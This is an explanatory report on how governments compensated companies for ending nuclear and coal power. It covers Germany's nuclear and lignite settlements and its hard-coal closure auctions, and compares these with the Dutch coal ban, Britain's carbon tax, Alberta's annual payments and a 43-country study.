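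The amendment had never taken effect. It was supposed to do so once the European Commission, which polices state subsidies, had approved it or issued a binding statement that approval was unnecessary. The government never formally applied. It had only an informal letter in which the Commission's competition department assumed that no application was needed, and the environment ministry announced that the law was in force based on that letter. The Federal Constitutional Court pointed out in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that the Commission's own rules describe such letters as non-binding.

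The judges also found fault with the amendment's contents, so bringing it into force would not have been enough. An owner could claim compensation only after seriously trying to sell its unused quantities to other companies on adequate terms. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the owner could not know in advance which terms it had to accept. It therefore had to either take a bad price or hold out for a better one and risk getting nothing.

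Vattenfall later complained that this rule had forced it to sell electricity allowances to E.ON at €27.83 per megawatt-hour, far below their full value. Vattenfall had an interest in making the price look low, but its bargaining position was poor because E.ON was the main buyer and knew that Vattenfall might lose its compensation by refusing to sell.

Joint ownership caused another problem. Vattenfall owned half of Krümmel and two-thirds of Brunsbüttel, and E.ON owned the rest. The amendment limited compensation to Vattenfall's share of each plant, but the judges considered it too vague to rule out E.ON claiming part of that reduced sum. If Krümmel's unused electricity were worth 100, the government would pay 50, and Vattenfall would end up with 25 if E.ON was entitled to half. Verfassungsblog's *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (2020), a commentary on the ruling, called the government's defeat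 avoidable and predictable.

### From unused electricity to €2.43 billion

The government then negotiated with the companies and reached a settlement in March 2021. Each company's award was based on the electricity it could no longer produce, multiplied by the forgone profit per megawatt-hour.

The two sides set p at €33.22. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the draft of the law that put the settlement into effect, they started from actual electricity prices since 2019, subtracted the full cost of production, and adjusted for other factors such as interest and tax. For example, if electricity sold for €50 per megawatt-hour and cost €20 to produce, the forgone profit would be €30 before those adjustments. The accounting firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed the calculation for the government and found the result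 appropriate.

RWE could not use 25.9 million MWh of its generation allowance from the Mülheim-Kärlich deal in its own plants. It received €33.22 per MWh in compensation, or €860.4 million in total.

Vattenfall's award had three parts. Two covered electricity it could not use, 7.333 million MWh from Brunsbüttel (€243.6 million) and 28.023 million MWh from Krümmel (€930.9 million). The third covered another 13 million MWh from Krümmel, which E.ON could still use in its own plants and agreed to buy at €13.92 per MWh. The government added €19.30 per MWh, or €250.9 million in total, so that Vattenfall received the full €33.22. The environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, puts E.ON's contribution at €181 million, which the government would otherwise have had to pay.

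The government paid another €142.5 million for investments that the reversal of 2011 had made worthless.

| Company | For unused electricity (€ million) | For investments (€ million) | Total from the government (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

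E.ON gained more than the table shows. It received free use of its share of the electricity allowances from Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, and Vattenfall had to refund what E.ON had already paid for allowances from those plants.

The government's timing was lucky. Under the 2018 amendment, the companies would have learned the exact sums only in 2023. German wholesale electricity prices averaged more than €200 per megawatt-hour in 2022 because of the energy crisis, and a formula based on actual prices might have produced a far larger bill.

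According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*, the environment ministry's state secretary, Jochen Flasbarth, called the €2.43 billion in compensation significantly less than the companies had expected, while Friends of the Earth Germany thought it much too high. The companies' original demands are a poor standard for judging the amount, because claimants have an incentive to ask for a lot at first.

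The compensation formula put RWE and Vattenfall in roughly the same position as competitors that could still use their electricity allowances, as the court had asked. It paid full profits even for electricity allocated to plants that had stood idle for years. This was defensible because the 2002 law had let owners move those allowances to working plants and set no deadline for using them.

### Vattenfall's arbitration

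As a foreign investor, Vattenfall had also filed a case against Germany in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body linked to the World Bank. It brought the case under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border investments in energy. It claimed €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record kept by the UN's trade and development body. Vattenfall argued, among other things, that Germany had unlawfully expropriated its investments. The Constitutional Court rejected that argument under German law in 2016, but the arbitrators were applying a treaty and could have reached a different conclusion.

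Germany tried repeatedly to stop the case. According to the timeline in *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*, the tribunal rejected Germany's main objection, based on European Union law, in 2018, and two attempts to disqualify all three arbitrators failed. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) shows that the arbitrators saw the case as a dispute over whether owners should be compensated for closing plants early once a democratic decision had been made, not over whether Germany should have nuclear power. They never ruled on that question, because the settlement ended the case in November 2021.

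In *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, the economist Boué (2021) argued that the government had paid far too much. He thought Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won, because claims in investment arbitration are usually wildly inflated. But if Germany had lost, it would have paid that sum or more after further years of legal fees, and the Constitutional Court had already ordered it to compensate Vattenfall whatever the arbitrators decided.

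### What the government got for its money

In return for the payment, all four companies agreed to drop every case over the 2011 law, in Germany and abroad, and to bring no new ones. Each side paid its own legal costs, and they split the court fees. The government expected that without an agreement, the companies would challenge its next law too. It estimated that the final negotiations, which followed almost a decade of lawsuits, took three meetings of about five hours each and cost the two sides about €74,000 in staff time.

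The payment did not close any plants. Brunsbüttel and Krümmel had been permanently shut since 2011, and the government stressed that the settlement did not affect the closing dates of the remaining plants. The last three reactors stopped in April 2023, a few months late because the government kept them running through the winter of the energy crisis.

The government did not need the companies' consent. A large majority in parliament had voted for the accelerated exit, with broad public support, and the industry had failed to stop it. The companies had a legal claim to compensation but could not veto the exit, which helps to explain why they received only forgone profit on a limited quantity of electricity.

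Germany could have avoided most of the compensation. The Constitutional Court noted that different closing dates for individual plants would have let each company use up its electricity allowance without delaying the final exit. That would have saved nearly all of the €2.29 billion for unused electricity. The other €142.5 million resulted from an extension that had lasted less than a year.

### Paying the state to take the waste

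In 2017 the companies had paid the state a much larger sum, about €24 billion, to take over their nuclear waste. Under the polluter-pays principle, German law made the owners responsible for dismantling their plants and disposing of the waste. By the end of 2014 they had set aside €38 billion for this. But according to Clean Energy Wire's *Securing utility payments for the nuclear clean-up*, much of that was tied up in assets such as power stations, whose value was uncertain as the companies' earnings fell. E.ON was also splitting in two, and its liability for the part it was spinning off might have ended after five years.

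The government therefore preferred to be paid immediately. Under the contract, the companies still had to dismantle their plants and package the waste, but the state took over storage and final disposal. The companies paid a base amount of more than €17 billion, plus a surcharge of 35.5% in case disposal cost more than expected or the money earned less. For every €100 of expected costs, they paid €135.50. If the actual cost is €120, the state will have money left over, but if it is €200, taxpayers will have to pay the other €64.50.

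The companies cannot be asked to make up a shortfall. Their payment released them from their liabilities for waste management, according to Davies, Kassow and Wilhelm (2017), lawyers who described the deal when the payment was made. KENFO, the fund that holds the money, started with this one-off payment, and its founding law does not provide for further contributions.

That release benefited the companies, even though they were the ones paying. The European Commission (2017) treated the arrangement as state support and approved it as proportionate. The release's value depends on costs that are very hard to predict. Estimates for finding, building and operating just the repository for highly radioactive waste ranged from €10 billion to €70 billion, and the work will probably continue into the next century.

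## Germany's coal phase-out: negotiated sums and auctions

In February 2021, a month before it settled with the nuclear companies, the German government signed a contract to pay €4.35 billion for the closure of plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. RWE, one of the nuclear companies, was to get €2.6 billion, and LEAG, the main lignite company in eastern Germany, €1.75 billion. Parliament had written both sums into a law in August 2020. The same law set up reverse auctions to set compensation for plants that burn hard coal.

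### Why the government chose to pay

Coal supplied 28% of Germany's electricity in 2019, about two-thirds of it from lignite. In June 2018 the government appointed a commission with members from politics, business and wider society to draw up a plan for ending coal power that all sides could accept. In January 2019 the commission proposed a phase-out by 2038 at the latest, with negotiated closures for lignite and auctions for hard coal.

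*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which approved the payment to RWE, describes three alternatives that the German government rejected. Under the EU's emissions trading system, which makes power companies buy an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, the government could not have planned which plants would close or when. A national minimum carbon price would also have made closures hard to plan, since a low price might close too few plants and a high one too many at once. Ordering plants to close without payment would have interfered more severely with the owners' property rights.

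The government saw two obstacles to auctioning lignite closures. The first was that lignite plants and nearby mines depend on each other, because lignite contains too little energy to be worth transporting far. Mines need years of planning, which an auction with an unpredictable result would disrupt. The second obstacle was a lack of competition, because RWE and LEAG together owned 90% of lignite capacity.

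### What the lignite contract bought

The law set a latest closing date for each large lignite unit. RWE had to close its first by the end of 2020 and its last by the end of 2038. LEAG did not have to close any unit permanently until the end of 2028. The companies were to receive the money in 15 equal yearly instalments, starting in 2020 for RWE and 2025 for LEAG, and had to use it to restore their opencast mines.

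In return, the companies gave up their right to challenge the closures in German courts or before international arbitrators. By then the government had spent almost nine years defending itself against Vattenfall's arbitration claim over nuclear power, and LEAG's Czech owners might have brought a similar one. The companies also agreed that the government could bring forward closures planned for the 2030s by up to three years without further payment, if it gave them five years' notice.

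An owner who closed a unit early still received the full sum. The government pointed to this when critics complained that the payments would keep unprofitable plants open. Three units were also due payments, separate from the €4.35 billion, for spending one to four years in reserve before they closed.

### Profits as far ahead as 2061

EU rules allowed these payments only if they were no larger than necessary. In March 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation because it doubted that the payments met this condition. Its opening decision, *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), sets out how the government had tried to justify the sums.

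The government converted the instalments and the profits that the companies would forgo into present values, then compared the two. A present value is what a future payment is worth today. At the government's discount rate of 7.5%, €100 due in ten years is worth about €49 now.

| Present value (€ million) | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1,337 | 565 |
| Forgone profit, all units | 1,525 | 1,291 |
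| Forgone profit, only units closing by 2030 | 640 | 370 |

The payments looked justified only if the calculation included the units due to close after 2030, some of which the government assumed would otherwise have run until 2061. It assumed lifespans of 48 to 70 years for RWE's units, although a study it had commissioned used 40 to 55. One unit, Niederaußem D, opened in 1968 and closed at the end of 2020. The government counted another 14 years of profit for it but could not confirm that it would have met the stricter pollution standards due in August 2021.

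The assumed carbon price was also out of date. The government had taken its long-term figures from a 2018 report in which the International Energy Agency forecast a price of $25 a tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040. The actual price averaged €25 in 2020 and €53 in 2021.

Carbon prices matter so much because a lignite plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A €10 rise in the carbon price per tonne therefore adds about €10 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Mining the lignite adds about €15.50 per megawatt-hour, by the figures the government later used. The table shows what such a plant would have had left for its other costs at each year's average prices.

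| Year | Power price (€/MWh) | Carbon price (€/tonne) | Left after carbon and mining (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5 | 25 | −10 |
| 2021 | 96.8 | 53 | 28 |
| 2022 | 235.4 | 81 | 139 |

On 2020 prices, closing the plant would have saved its owner money. Two years later, closing it would have meant giving up a fortune.

### The charge of overcompensation

Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, objected in its *Assessment of the planned compensation payments* to lump sums that nobody outside the talks could check. It calculated what a generous formula would have paid instead. Under the conditions then foreseeable, it found no justification for LEAG's €1.75 billion, and it thought RWE's €2.6 billion was defensible only if converting the mines proved expensive enough.

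Greenpeace went much further, telling the European Commission that the government had chosen arbitrary carbon and power prices, ignored the fixed costs that owners save by closing, and paid for four or five years of lost profit when three would have been enough. These corrections would have reduced compensation to at most €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG. These figures date from before the energy crisis, which made lignite far more profitable than Greenpeace or the government had expected.

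LEAG's case also depended on two mine extensions, at Mühlrose and Welzow-Süd, that did not yet have the necessary permits. Without the extensions, its plants would have run out of lignite sooner. In one scenario, based on plans drawn up by the mines' previous owner, Vattenfall, the present value of LEAG's lost profit was €371 million, well below the €565 million it would receive. The government replied that LEAG had replaced those plans when it took over the mines.

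The government also defended the price by comparing it with an earlier scheme, which had paid €600 million per gigawatt for lignite plants to go into reserve before closing. The new payments averaged €483 million per gigawatt. This defence is weak because the earlier scheme may itself have been too generous.

Its better argument was that the contract included things a court or a formula would not have priced, such as the waiver of lawsuits and the option of earlier closure. The government also valued what it called "social pacification", meaning that companies and coal regions would accept the phase-out instead of fighting it. RWE put its total losses at €8.7 billion, with €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs.

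### RWE leaves in 2030 for the same price

On 4 October 2022, RWE agreed to close its three newest units, with a combined capacity of about 3 gigawatts, in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. In return, the government let it run two older units for another 15 months, until March 2024, to save gas during the energy crisis. RWE received no extra compensation, but the last instalment would now come in 2029 instead of 2034.

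The government thought the additional earnings from the older units would help make up for what RWE lost after 2030. Competitors suspected that RWE also expected subsidies for new gas plants on the same sites, though the government denied having guaranteed any. RWE agreed to give up almost nine years of production at these three units for no extra payment, which suggests that it did not expect those years to be very profitable. Yet the three units and one other had accounted for more than half of the lost profit in the government's first calculation.

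The government then justified the €2.6 billion differently. It counted only the profits that the nine units due to close by March 2025 would forgo up to the end of 2026. It based the calculation on futures prices, at which companies were already trading power and carbon allowances for later delivery, instead of long-range forecasts. The forgone profits had a present value of €2.2 billion, compared with €1.7 billion for the payment. The European Commission left out the profits for 2026, found that €2.0 billion remained, and approved the payment on 11 December 2023.

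A group of local energy companies complained that high prices caused by Russia's war were being used to justify a sum promised under completely different conditions. The complaint had some basis, since the new calculation showed no lost profit for Niederaußem D, the only unit valued at the futures prices of late 2020. But RWE did give up very profitable production when it closed its next units in 2021 and 2022. Agreeing on a fixed sum in advance meant taking a risk on power prices, and the sum looks too high at the prices of 2020 and too low at those of 2022.

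### A payment that German law did not require

The European Commission also concluded that Germany could have closed RWE's plants on the same dates without paying anything. RWE would have written off the cost of 14 of its 16 units by then. The other two would still have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030, but RWE had opened them in 2012, when it should have known that climate policy might shorten their lives. The law also gave RWE time to adjust before nearly all the closures. The Commission cited a 2009 German ruling on the welfare of laying hens, which held that owners who have not yet recovered their investment have no right to be spared new rules.

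RWE and LEAG compared themselves to the owners of nuclear plants, who had won compensation in court. The Commission rejected the comparison because the law had allotted the nuclear companies fixed quantities of electricity, whereas nobody had promised the lignite companies anything similar. Some lawyers disagreed, and an article published by the legal publisher Lexxion argued that closure makes plants and mines almost worthless and that German law permits such a severe restriction only with compensation.

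If the Commission was right, the payment to RWE bought its cooperation and the certainty that the closures would go ahead without years in court. The Commission accepted this as a legitimate purpose. It also found no breach of the polluter-pays principle, since the money covered losses from early closure, not the cost of cleaning up pollution.

### LEAG's fixed and conditional payments

LEAG could not use RWE's new calculation because most of LEAG's plants were to close much later, and futures markets do not reach that far ahead. The solution was to pay part of the money for costs that early closure would cause in any case, and to calculate the lost profits once the plants had closed. The European Commission gave this arrangement preliminary approval in June 2024. According to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025), parliament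 approved the amended contract on 6 November 2025, and the Commission announced its final approval on 18 November.

The fixed part is about €1.2 billion. Table.Media's *EU Commission makes Leag compensation partly conditional* (2024) reported that half was for restoring the mines and half for supporting employees. European Newsroom, a joint project of news agencies, reported that LEAG receives the money regardless of when it stops burning coal. The roughly €600 million for the mines is far more than the government's own consultants had estimated in 2020. They put LEAG's additional mining costs in Lusatia, its main region, at €14 million to €35 million, though they relied on public information and assumed different closing dates.

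The other part, up to €550 million, depends on whether the plants would have been profitable. The contract gives a formula for each unit (Bundestag, *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland*, 2025). The formula takes the futures price of power, adds any side income from heat or other products, and subtracts the costs that the owner avoids by closing. It then multiplies the result by the unit's capacity and the number of hours in which running the unit would have been profitable.

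Suppose an older 500-megawatt unit turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The fixed costs and fuel price below come from the contract, and the other figures are invented. The example ignores inflation and side income for simplicity.

| Item | € per MWh of electricity |
|---|---|
| Power price | 120.00 |
| Fuel (€1.97 ÷ 0.40) | −4.93 |
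| Carbon (1 tonne at €70) | −70.00 |
| Other materials | −2.00 |
| Fixed costs of the plant | −19.52 |
| Fixed costs of the mine | −11.28 |
| Lost profit | 12.27 |

If the unit could have run profitably for 5,000 hours, it would have produced 2.5 million megawatt-hours. LEAG's lost profit for the year would be 2.5 million × €12.27, or about €30.7 million. If carbon cost €85 instead of €70, the unit would have lost €2.73 per megawatt-hour, and LEAG would get nothing for the unit.

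The government repeats the calculation for up to five years after a unit's scheduled closure, but not for any year after 2042. If the result is zero or negative two years in a row, payments for that unit end. A yearly ceiling spreads large claims over several years, and a separate formula covers lost profits from lignite briquettes and dust.

This formula moves much of the risk of a wrong forecast from taxpayers to LEAG. The government keeps up to €550 million if lignite turns out to be unprofitable, and LEAG cannot receive more than €1.75 billion in total even if lignite is extremely profitable.

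But the formula also weakens the incentive to close early. LEAG normally loses the conditional payment for any unit it closes before the scheduled date, unless the government has brought the date forward. Suppose a unit is losing €5 million a year and is scheduled to close in a year. If LEAG expects the formula to pay more than €5 million afterwards, because power prices might recover, it has a reason to keep burning lignite for another year. It would not have had this reason under the original contract.

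### Auctions for hard coal

Hard-coal plants can burn coal imported from as far away as Australia, so closing one does not leave a nearby mine without a customer. There were also many more owners than in lignite, so they could compete with one another. The law let them bid for closure payments in seven auctions, which were also open to small lignite plants. Each owner named a price per megawatt of capacity, up to a legal maximum that fell from €165,000 in the first auction to €89,000 in the last, so owners who waited risked getting less.

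The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, ranked bids by the amount requested per tonne of carbon dioxide the plant had been emitting each year. For example, a 500-megawatt plant that emits 1.5 million tonnes a year might ask for €60,000 per megawatt, which is €30 million in total, or €20 per tonne. Another plant of the same size that emits 500,000 tonnes a year might ask for €20 million, or €40 per tonne. The first plant wins although it costs more, because closing it removes three times as much carbon dioxide.

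Owners who did not win an auction also faced closure without compensation. Once the auctions were over, the regulator would order the remaining plants to close, starting with the oldest. An owner who expected to earn €40,000 per megawatt before such an order was better off accepting any higher payment. The owner of an old plant, which would be ordered to close early, might accept even a small payment.

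The first auction attracted many bids. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* puts the average accepted price at €66,259 per megawatt, about 40% of the maximum, and the total at €317 million. Individual prices ranged from €6,047 to €150,000. To attract the same plants with a single price, the government would have had to pay all of them €150,000 per megawatt, which would have more than doubled the total.

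The second auction was still competitive, with even the highest accepted bid well below the maximum, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Competition weakened in the third auction, where owners offered less capacity than the regulator wanted, so every bidder won, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

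| Auction | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity accepted (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| First (results December 2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 |
| Second (April 2021) | 1,500 | 1,514 |
| Third (July 2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 |
| Last (August 2023) | 542 | about 280 |

In the last auction, every bidder won again. Clean Energy Wire's *Low turnout in Germany's final auction for early coal power plant shutdowns* gives prices of €45,000 to €85,000 per megawatt, which implies a total of €13 million to €24 million. When owners expect too few bids, they have little reason to ask for less than the maximum, and the highest bid came within €4,000 of it. By then, the threat of closure without payment and the falling maximum held prices down more than competition did.

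Altogether, the auctions closed more than 40 facilities with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

### Selling a plant after five years

Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had two 800-megawatt units, was one of the winners of the first auction. It had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion to build. Even at the highest accepted price, Vattenfall would have received only €240 million for it.

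Critics found it odd to retire Moorburg, one of the country's most modern coal plants, while older, less efficient ones kept running. The ranking partly explains this, because it favoured plants with high total emissions, which a large plant can have even if it emits relatively little per megawatt-hour. But Vattenfall also chose to bid, and the low price suggests that it expected the plant to earn very little in the years ahead.

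The auction revealed that Vattenfall would accept a relatively low payment to close the plant, which it would have had every reason to hide in a private negotiation. There, it could have pointed to the €3 billion it had spent on the plant and demanded far more. In the auction, asking for too much risked losing the money to a competitor.

The first auction paid an average of €66 million per gigawatt, whereas the lignite contract paid €483 million. Overcompensation doesn't account for all of this difference, because lignite is cheaper to burn than imported coal and closing a lignite plant early also disrupts its mine and the jobs there. But RWE and LEAG had no rivals to undercut them, and they agreed their payments before anyone had threatened to close their plants without compensation.

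Neither method by itself guarantees lower emissions across Europe. When the government pays a German plant to close, a plant in Poland or Italy could use the emission allowances it no longer needs, and some of the pollution might simply move abroad. The law therefore provides for Germany to cancel allowances to match the additional cuts.

### Forty billion euros for the mining regions

In 2020 parliament promised the largest sum, up to €40 billion by 2038, to the mining regions rather than to either group of owners. Up to €14 billion was to help states and municipalities pay for their own investments, and up to €26 billion was for federal projects such as railways, roads and research institutes. The lignite industry employed about 20,000 people, so the package came to roughly €2 million per job.

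Most of that money was meant to give the regions an economy after coal, rather than to support workers directly. This was meant to win over state governments that could have resisted the phase-out. When the European Commission asked for comments, North Rhine-Westphalia, where RWE has its mines, defended the company's compensation as essential to the region's future. Saxony wanted the payments to reflect the cost of looking after employees.

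Under a separate scheme, workers over 58 who lose their jobs because of the phase-out can receive payments from the state until they retire. The environmental law group ClientEarth objected that the companies' compensation should therefore have been lower, because the state was paying for staff cuts that the companies would otherwise have had to finance.

Brandenburg and Saxony also secured protection against having to restore the mines at their own expense. LEAG's compensation goes into two special companies, whose assets are pledged to the two states. LEAG can withdraw money for restoration work only after completing the work, and needs the mining authority's consent. It can take out a surplus only if the special company keeps at least 10% more than the remaining work is expected to cost.

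## Coal closures with and without payment

RWE was to receive €2.6 billion for closing its lignite plants in Germany. It asked for about €1.4 billion for its coal plants in the Netherlands and got nothing. The Dutch parliament had banned coal power in 2019 without offering owners general compensation, and the courts upheld the ban. Britain also closed its coal plants without a compensation scheme, while the Canadian province of Alberta paid owners although it had no legal duty to.

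### The Dutch ban

The Dutch law took effect on 20 December 2019. It bans burning coal for electricity from 2025 in plants that turn less than 44% of their fuel's energy into electricity, and from 2030 in more efficient ones. Levashova (2023), in *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*, explains that owners could use the years before the ban applied to them to convert their plants to biomass or hydrogen. The minister told parliament that this transition period was compensation in kind. The law also lets the government help an owner who suffers disproportionately compared with the others.

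The owners of the newest plants stood to lose the most. RWE's plant at Eemshaven and Uniper's near Rotterdam opened in 2015 and 2016 with an expected life of about 40 years, and the ban cut that to about 15. DutchNews.nl (2022) put RWE's claim at €1.4 billion and Uniper's at €1 billion, although BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper had never disclosed a figure.

Both companies sued in the Dutch courts and filed arbitration claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, as Vattenfall had done against Germany. The Netherlands challenged the arbitrations in the courts of Germany, where both companies are based. In July 2023 Germany's highest civil court held that EU law left no valid basis for the two arbitrations. The arbitrators could have ignored the ruling, but RWE asked to withdraw its case that October, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), a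 letter to the Dutch parliament. Uniper had already dropped its claim at the request of the German government, which had taken over its parent company during the energy crisis. The two cases cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million, according to the campaign group SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023).

### Why the Dutch courts refused compensation

The Dutch state's lawyer told the Hague District Court that the companies' case was only about whether society must "buy off polluters" (translation published by Transnational Dispute Management). The court rejected the companies' claims in November 2022, and the Hague Court of Appeal upheld the decision against Uniper in June 2025 (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025).

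Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that takes property must normally pay for it. A state that only regulates how owners use their property must strike a fair balance between their interests and the public's, which it can sometimes do without paying. Uniper argued that the ban amounted to expropriation because it would leave the company with a worthless plant. The appeal judges disagreed, since Uniper would keep a lease of about 79 years on a valuable site in the port, where it had been planning to produce hydrogen. Even assuming that the plant would have to close altogether, they refused compensation.

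The main point against Uniper was that it should have foreseen the risk when it decided in April 2009 to invest about €1.6 billion. A 2005 government report had warned that a new coal plant would last until about 2050, by which time it would no longer be allowed to emit carbon dioxide. Ministers had since made clear that new plants would need to capture their emissions and store them underground. Uniper had said it expected full-scale capture to be feasible by 2020, but its plant never captured any emissions. The judges concluded that the ban was part of the normal risk of doing business.

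Uniper replied that the government had encouraged it to build. In 2003 the economy minister had written that anyone considering a coal plant must be certain that it could still run in 15 years, and in 2004 he said he favoured building one. But Uniper did get roughly 15 years to run its plant.

The state also argued that burning coal would be unprofitable after 2030, in which case the ban would cost Uniper nothing. The judges found too little evidence for this, partly because the prices of coal and of future carbon allowances had fallen. So Uniper may be giving up profits without compensation. Unlike Germany's nuclear companies, it had never received a fixed allowance of electricity in exchange for an earlier right.

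### What the Dutch government did pay for

RWE's other Dutch plant, Amer, opened in 1993 and had to stop using coal by 2025. RWE at first claimed €62 million for this. But Amer already ran entirely on biomass when the ban took effect, and the state had supported its conversion with €2.3 billion, according to a separate judgment by Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025). The money was a subsidy for biomass, not compensation for the ban, but it gave RWE a way to earn money from the plant without coal.

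The Dutch government did pay €52.5 million in compensation to Vattenfall, which had very little notice. The government had first planned to let the company's Hemweg plant in Amsterdam burn coal until the end of 2024, then moved the deadline to the end of 2019, days after the law took effect. It also offered up to €212.5 million to the owner of the Onyx plant in Rotterdam for closing voluntarily, but the owner declined in 2022, when the energy crisis had made coal very profitable.

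The newest Dutch plants can still burn coal until 2030. The ban has survived the courts, but a later parliament could still postpone it.

### Britain's carbon tax

In 2013 Britain began taxing the carbon in fuels burned for electricity, on top of the EU's carbon price. From 2015 the tax was about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power. Gas plants therefore ran more and coal plants less. Coal's share of Britain's electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 5% in 2018. The government announced in 2015 that the remaining coal plants would have to close within ten years, and the last one, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, shut on 30 September 2024.

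Most of Britain's coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners had long since recovered the cost of building them. European air-pollution rules were also forcing owners to close old plants or fit expensive equipment. Miners were the group most able to resist. But few were left by the time Britain taxed coal power, because the big conflict over the pits had taken place in the 1980s, when the government defeated a year-long strike and partly compensated miners who lost their jobs with redundancy payments.

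Some coal companies received public support for reasons other than closure. Drax, the largest plant, converted most of its units to biomass with the help of subsidies. Several others received payments for being available in winter, which gave them a reason to stay open longer.

With a tax, a government doesn't have to estimate owners' lost profits, because each owner decides when its plant is no longer worth running. But Britain had plenty of gas plants ready to replace coal, and customers paid part of the tax through their electricity bills.

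### Alberta's annual payments

Alberta decided in 2015 to end coal power by 2030. Of its 18 coal-fired units, 12 were already due to close or switch to gas before then, according to *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants*. In November 2016 the province agreed to pay the three companies that owned the other six a combined C$97 million a year from 2017 to 2030, or C$1.36 billion in all. The money came from a carbon charge on large industrial emitters.

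The payments covered money already invested, but not forgone profit. The formula started with a unit's book value, the part of its cost not yet written off, and counted only the share for the years after 2030. For example, a modern unit might have had a book value of C$450 million in 2016 and been able to run until 2061. Of its remaining 45 years, 31 fell after 2030, so the formula counted 31/45 of the book value, or C$310 million. A deduction of 20% for modern units (10% for older designs) left C$248 million. At a discount rate of 3%, that was worth C$164 million in 2016, which the province would pay with interest in 14 annual instalments of about C$14.5 million.

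The formula did not require anyone to forecast electricity or carbon prices, a task that had caused much trouble in Germany. Its weakness is that it paid for past spending whether or not the unit would have made money after 2030.

Paying by the year also let the province attach conditions. TransAlta, one of the three companies, had to keep its head office in Alberta, keep investing there, and contribute to programmes for affected workers and communities. It gave up the right to sue over the phase-out and would have to return all the money if it burned coal after 2030.

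The owners left coal much sooner than the contracts required, and Alberta's last coal-fired unit switched to gas in 2024. Cheap gas and rising carbon charges had made coal less attractive, so the payments probably exceeded what the owners lost. The money may also have helped them convert early.

TransAlta's contract stated that the province had no legal obligation to compensate the company. Alberta paid partly to reassure investors, who seemed pleased. Lewis (2016), in *Alberta makes $1.36-billion deal with power producers to shutter coal units*, reported that TransAlta's shares rose 17% the next day and that shares in Capital Power, another recipient, rose almost 10%. Some of this rise may have had other causes, because the province settled a separate dispute with Capital Power at the same time and was overhauling its electricity market. IISD's *Alberta coal phase out*, a case study by a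 Canadian think tank, credits the payments and the help for workers with winning support from unions and coal companies.

Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied some of the plants, received nothing under the deal and took Canada to arbitration, complaining that Alberta had paid only local companies.

### Compensation in 43 countries

The broadest comparison is *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2024). It covers all 43 countries that had set a date for ending coal power while they still had coal plants. It also covers South Africa, which had a compensation policy but no end date. The researchers searched official documents and consulted experts, and found compensation policies in 23 of the 43 countries. The other 20, including Britain, had none.

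The compensation estimates include only public money, but they cover much more than payments to owners. They also count regional development, support for workers and investment in renewable energy. All of South Korea's $12 billion, for example, was for renewables and other low-carbon infrastructure. Where a sum was uncertain, the estimate is the midpoint of a low and a high figure.

Planned compensation came to an estimated $209 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion) across the 21 countries where it could be quantified. Germany accounted for $66 billion, Indonesia for $55 billion and Vietnam for $43 billion. Indonesia and Vietnam, like South Africa, have agreements under which rich countries help pay for the move away from coal. But donors had committed only $9 billion to Indonesia and $7 billion to Vietnam. The other $82 billion of the two countries' total rests on the assumption that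 donors will keep paying until both have given up coal in the 2040s. The United States withdrew from all three agreements in 2025.

Outside these agreements, about two-thirds of the money was for regional development. Coal companies in six countries were due $23 billion, and only $6 billion went directly to workers.

Nacke and colleagues also tested whether more ambitious countries pay more. They measured ambition as the emissions a country would avoid by closing its coal plants before the usual retirement age. A plant that emits 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and closes ten years early avoids 30 million tonnes. Countries paid an average of $37.50 per tonne avoided, or about $1.1 billion for a plant like that. The link between ambition and payment held across 39 countries after allowing for differences in wealth, state capacity, the size of the coal industry and access to foreign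 money. Every country with a large coal fleet and a fairly ambitious pledge had a compensation policy.

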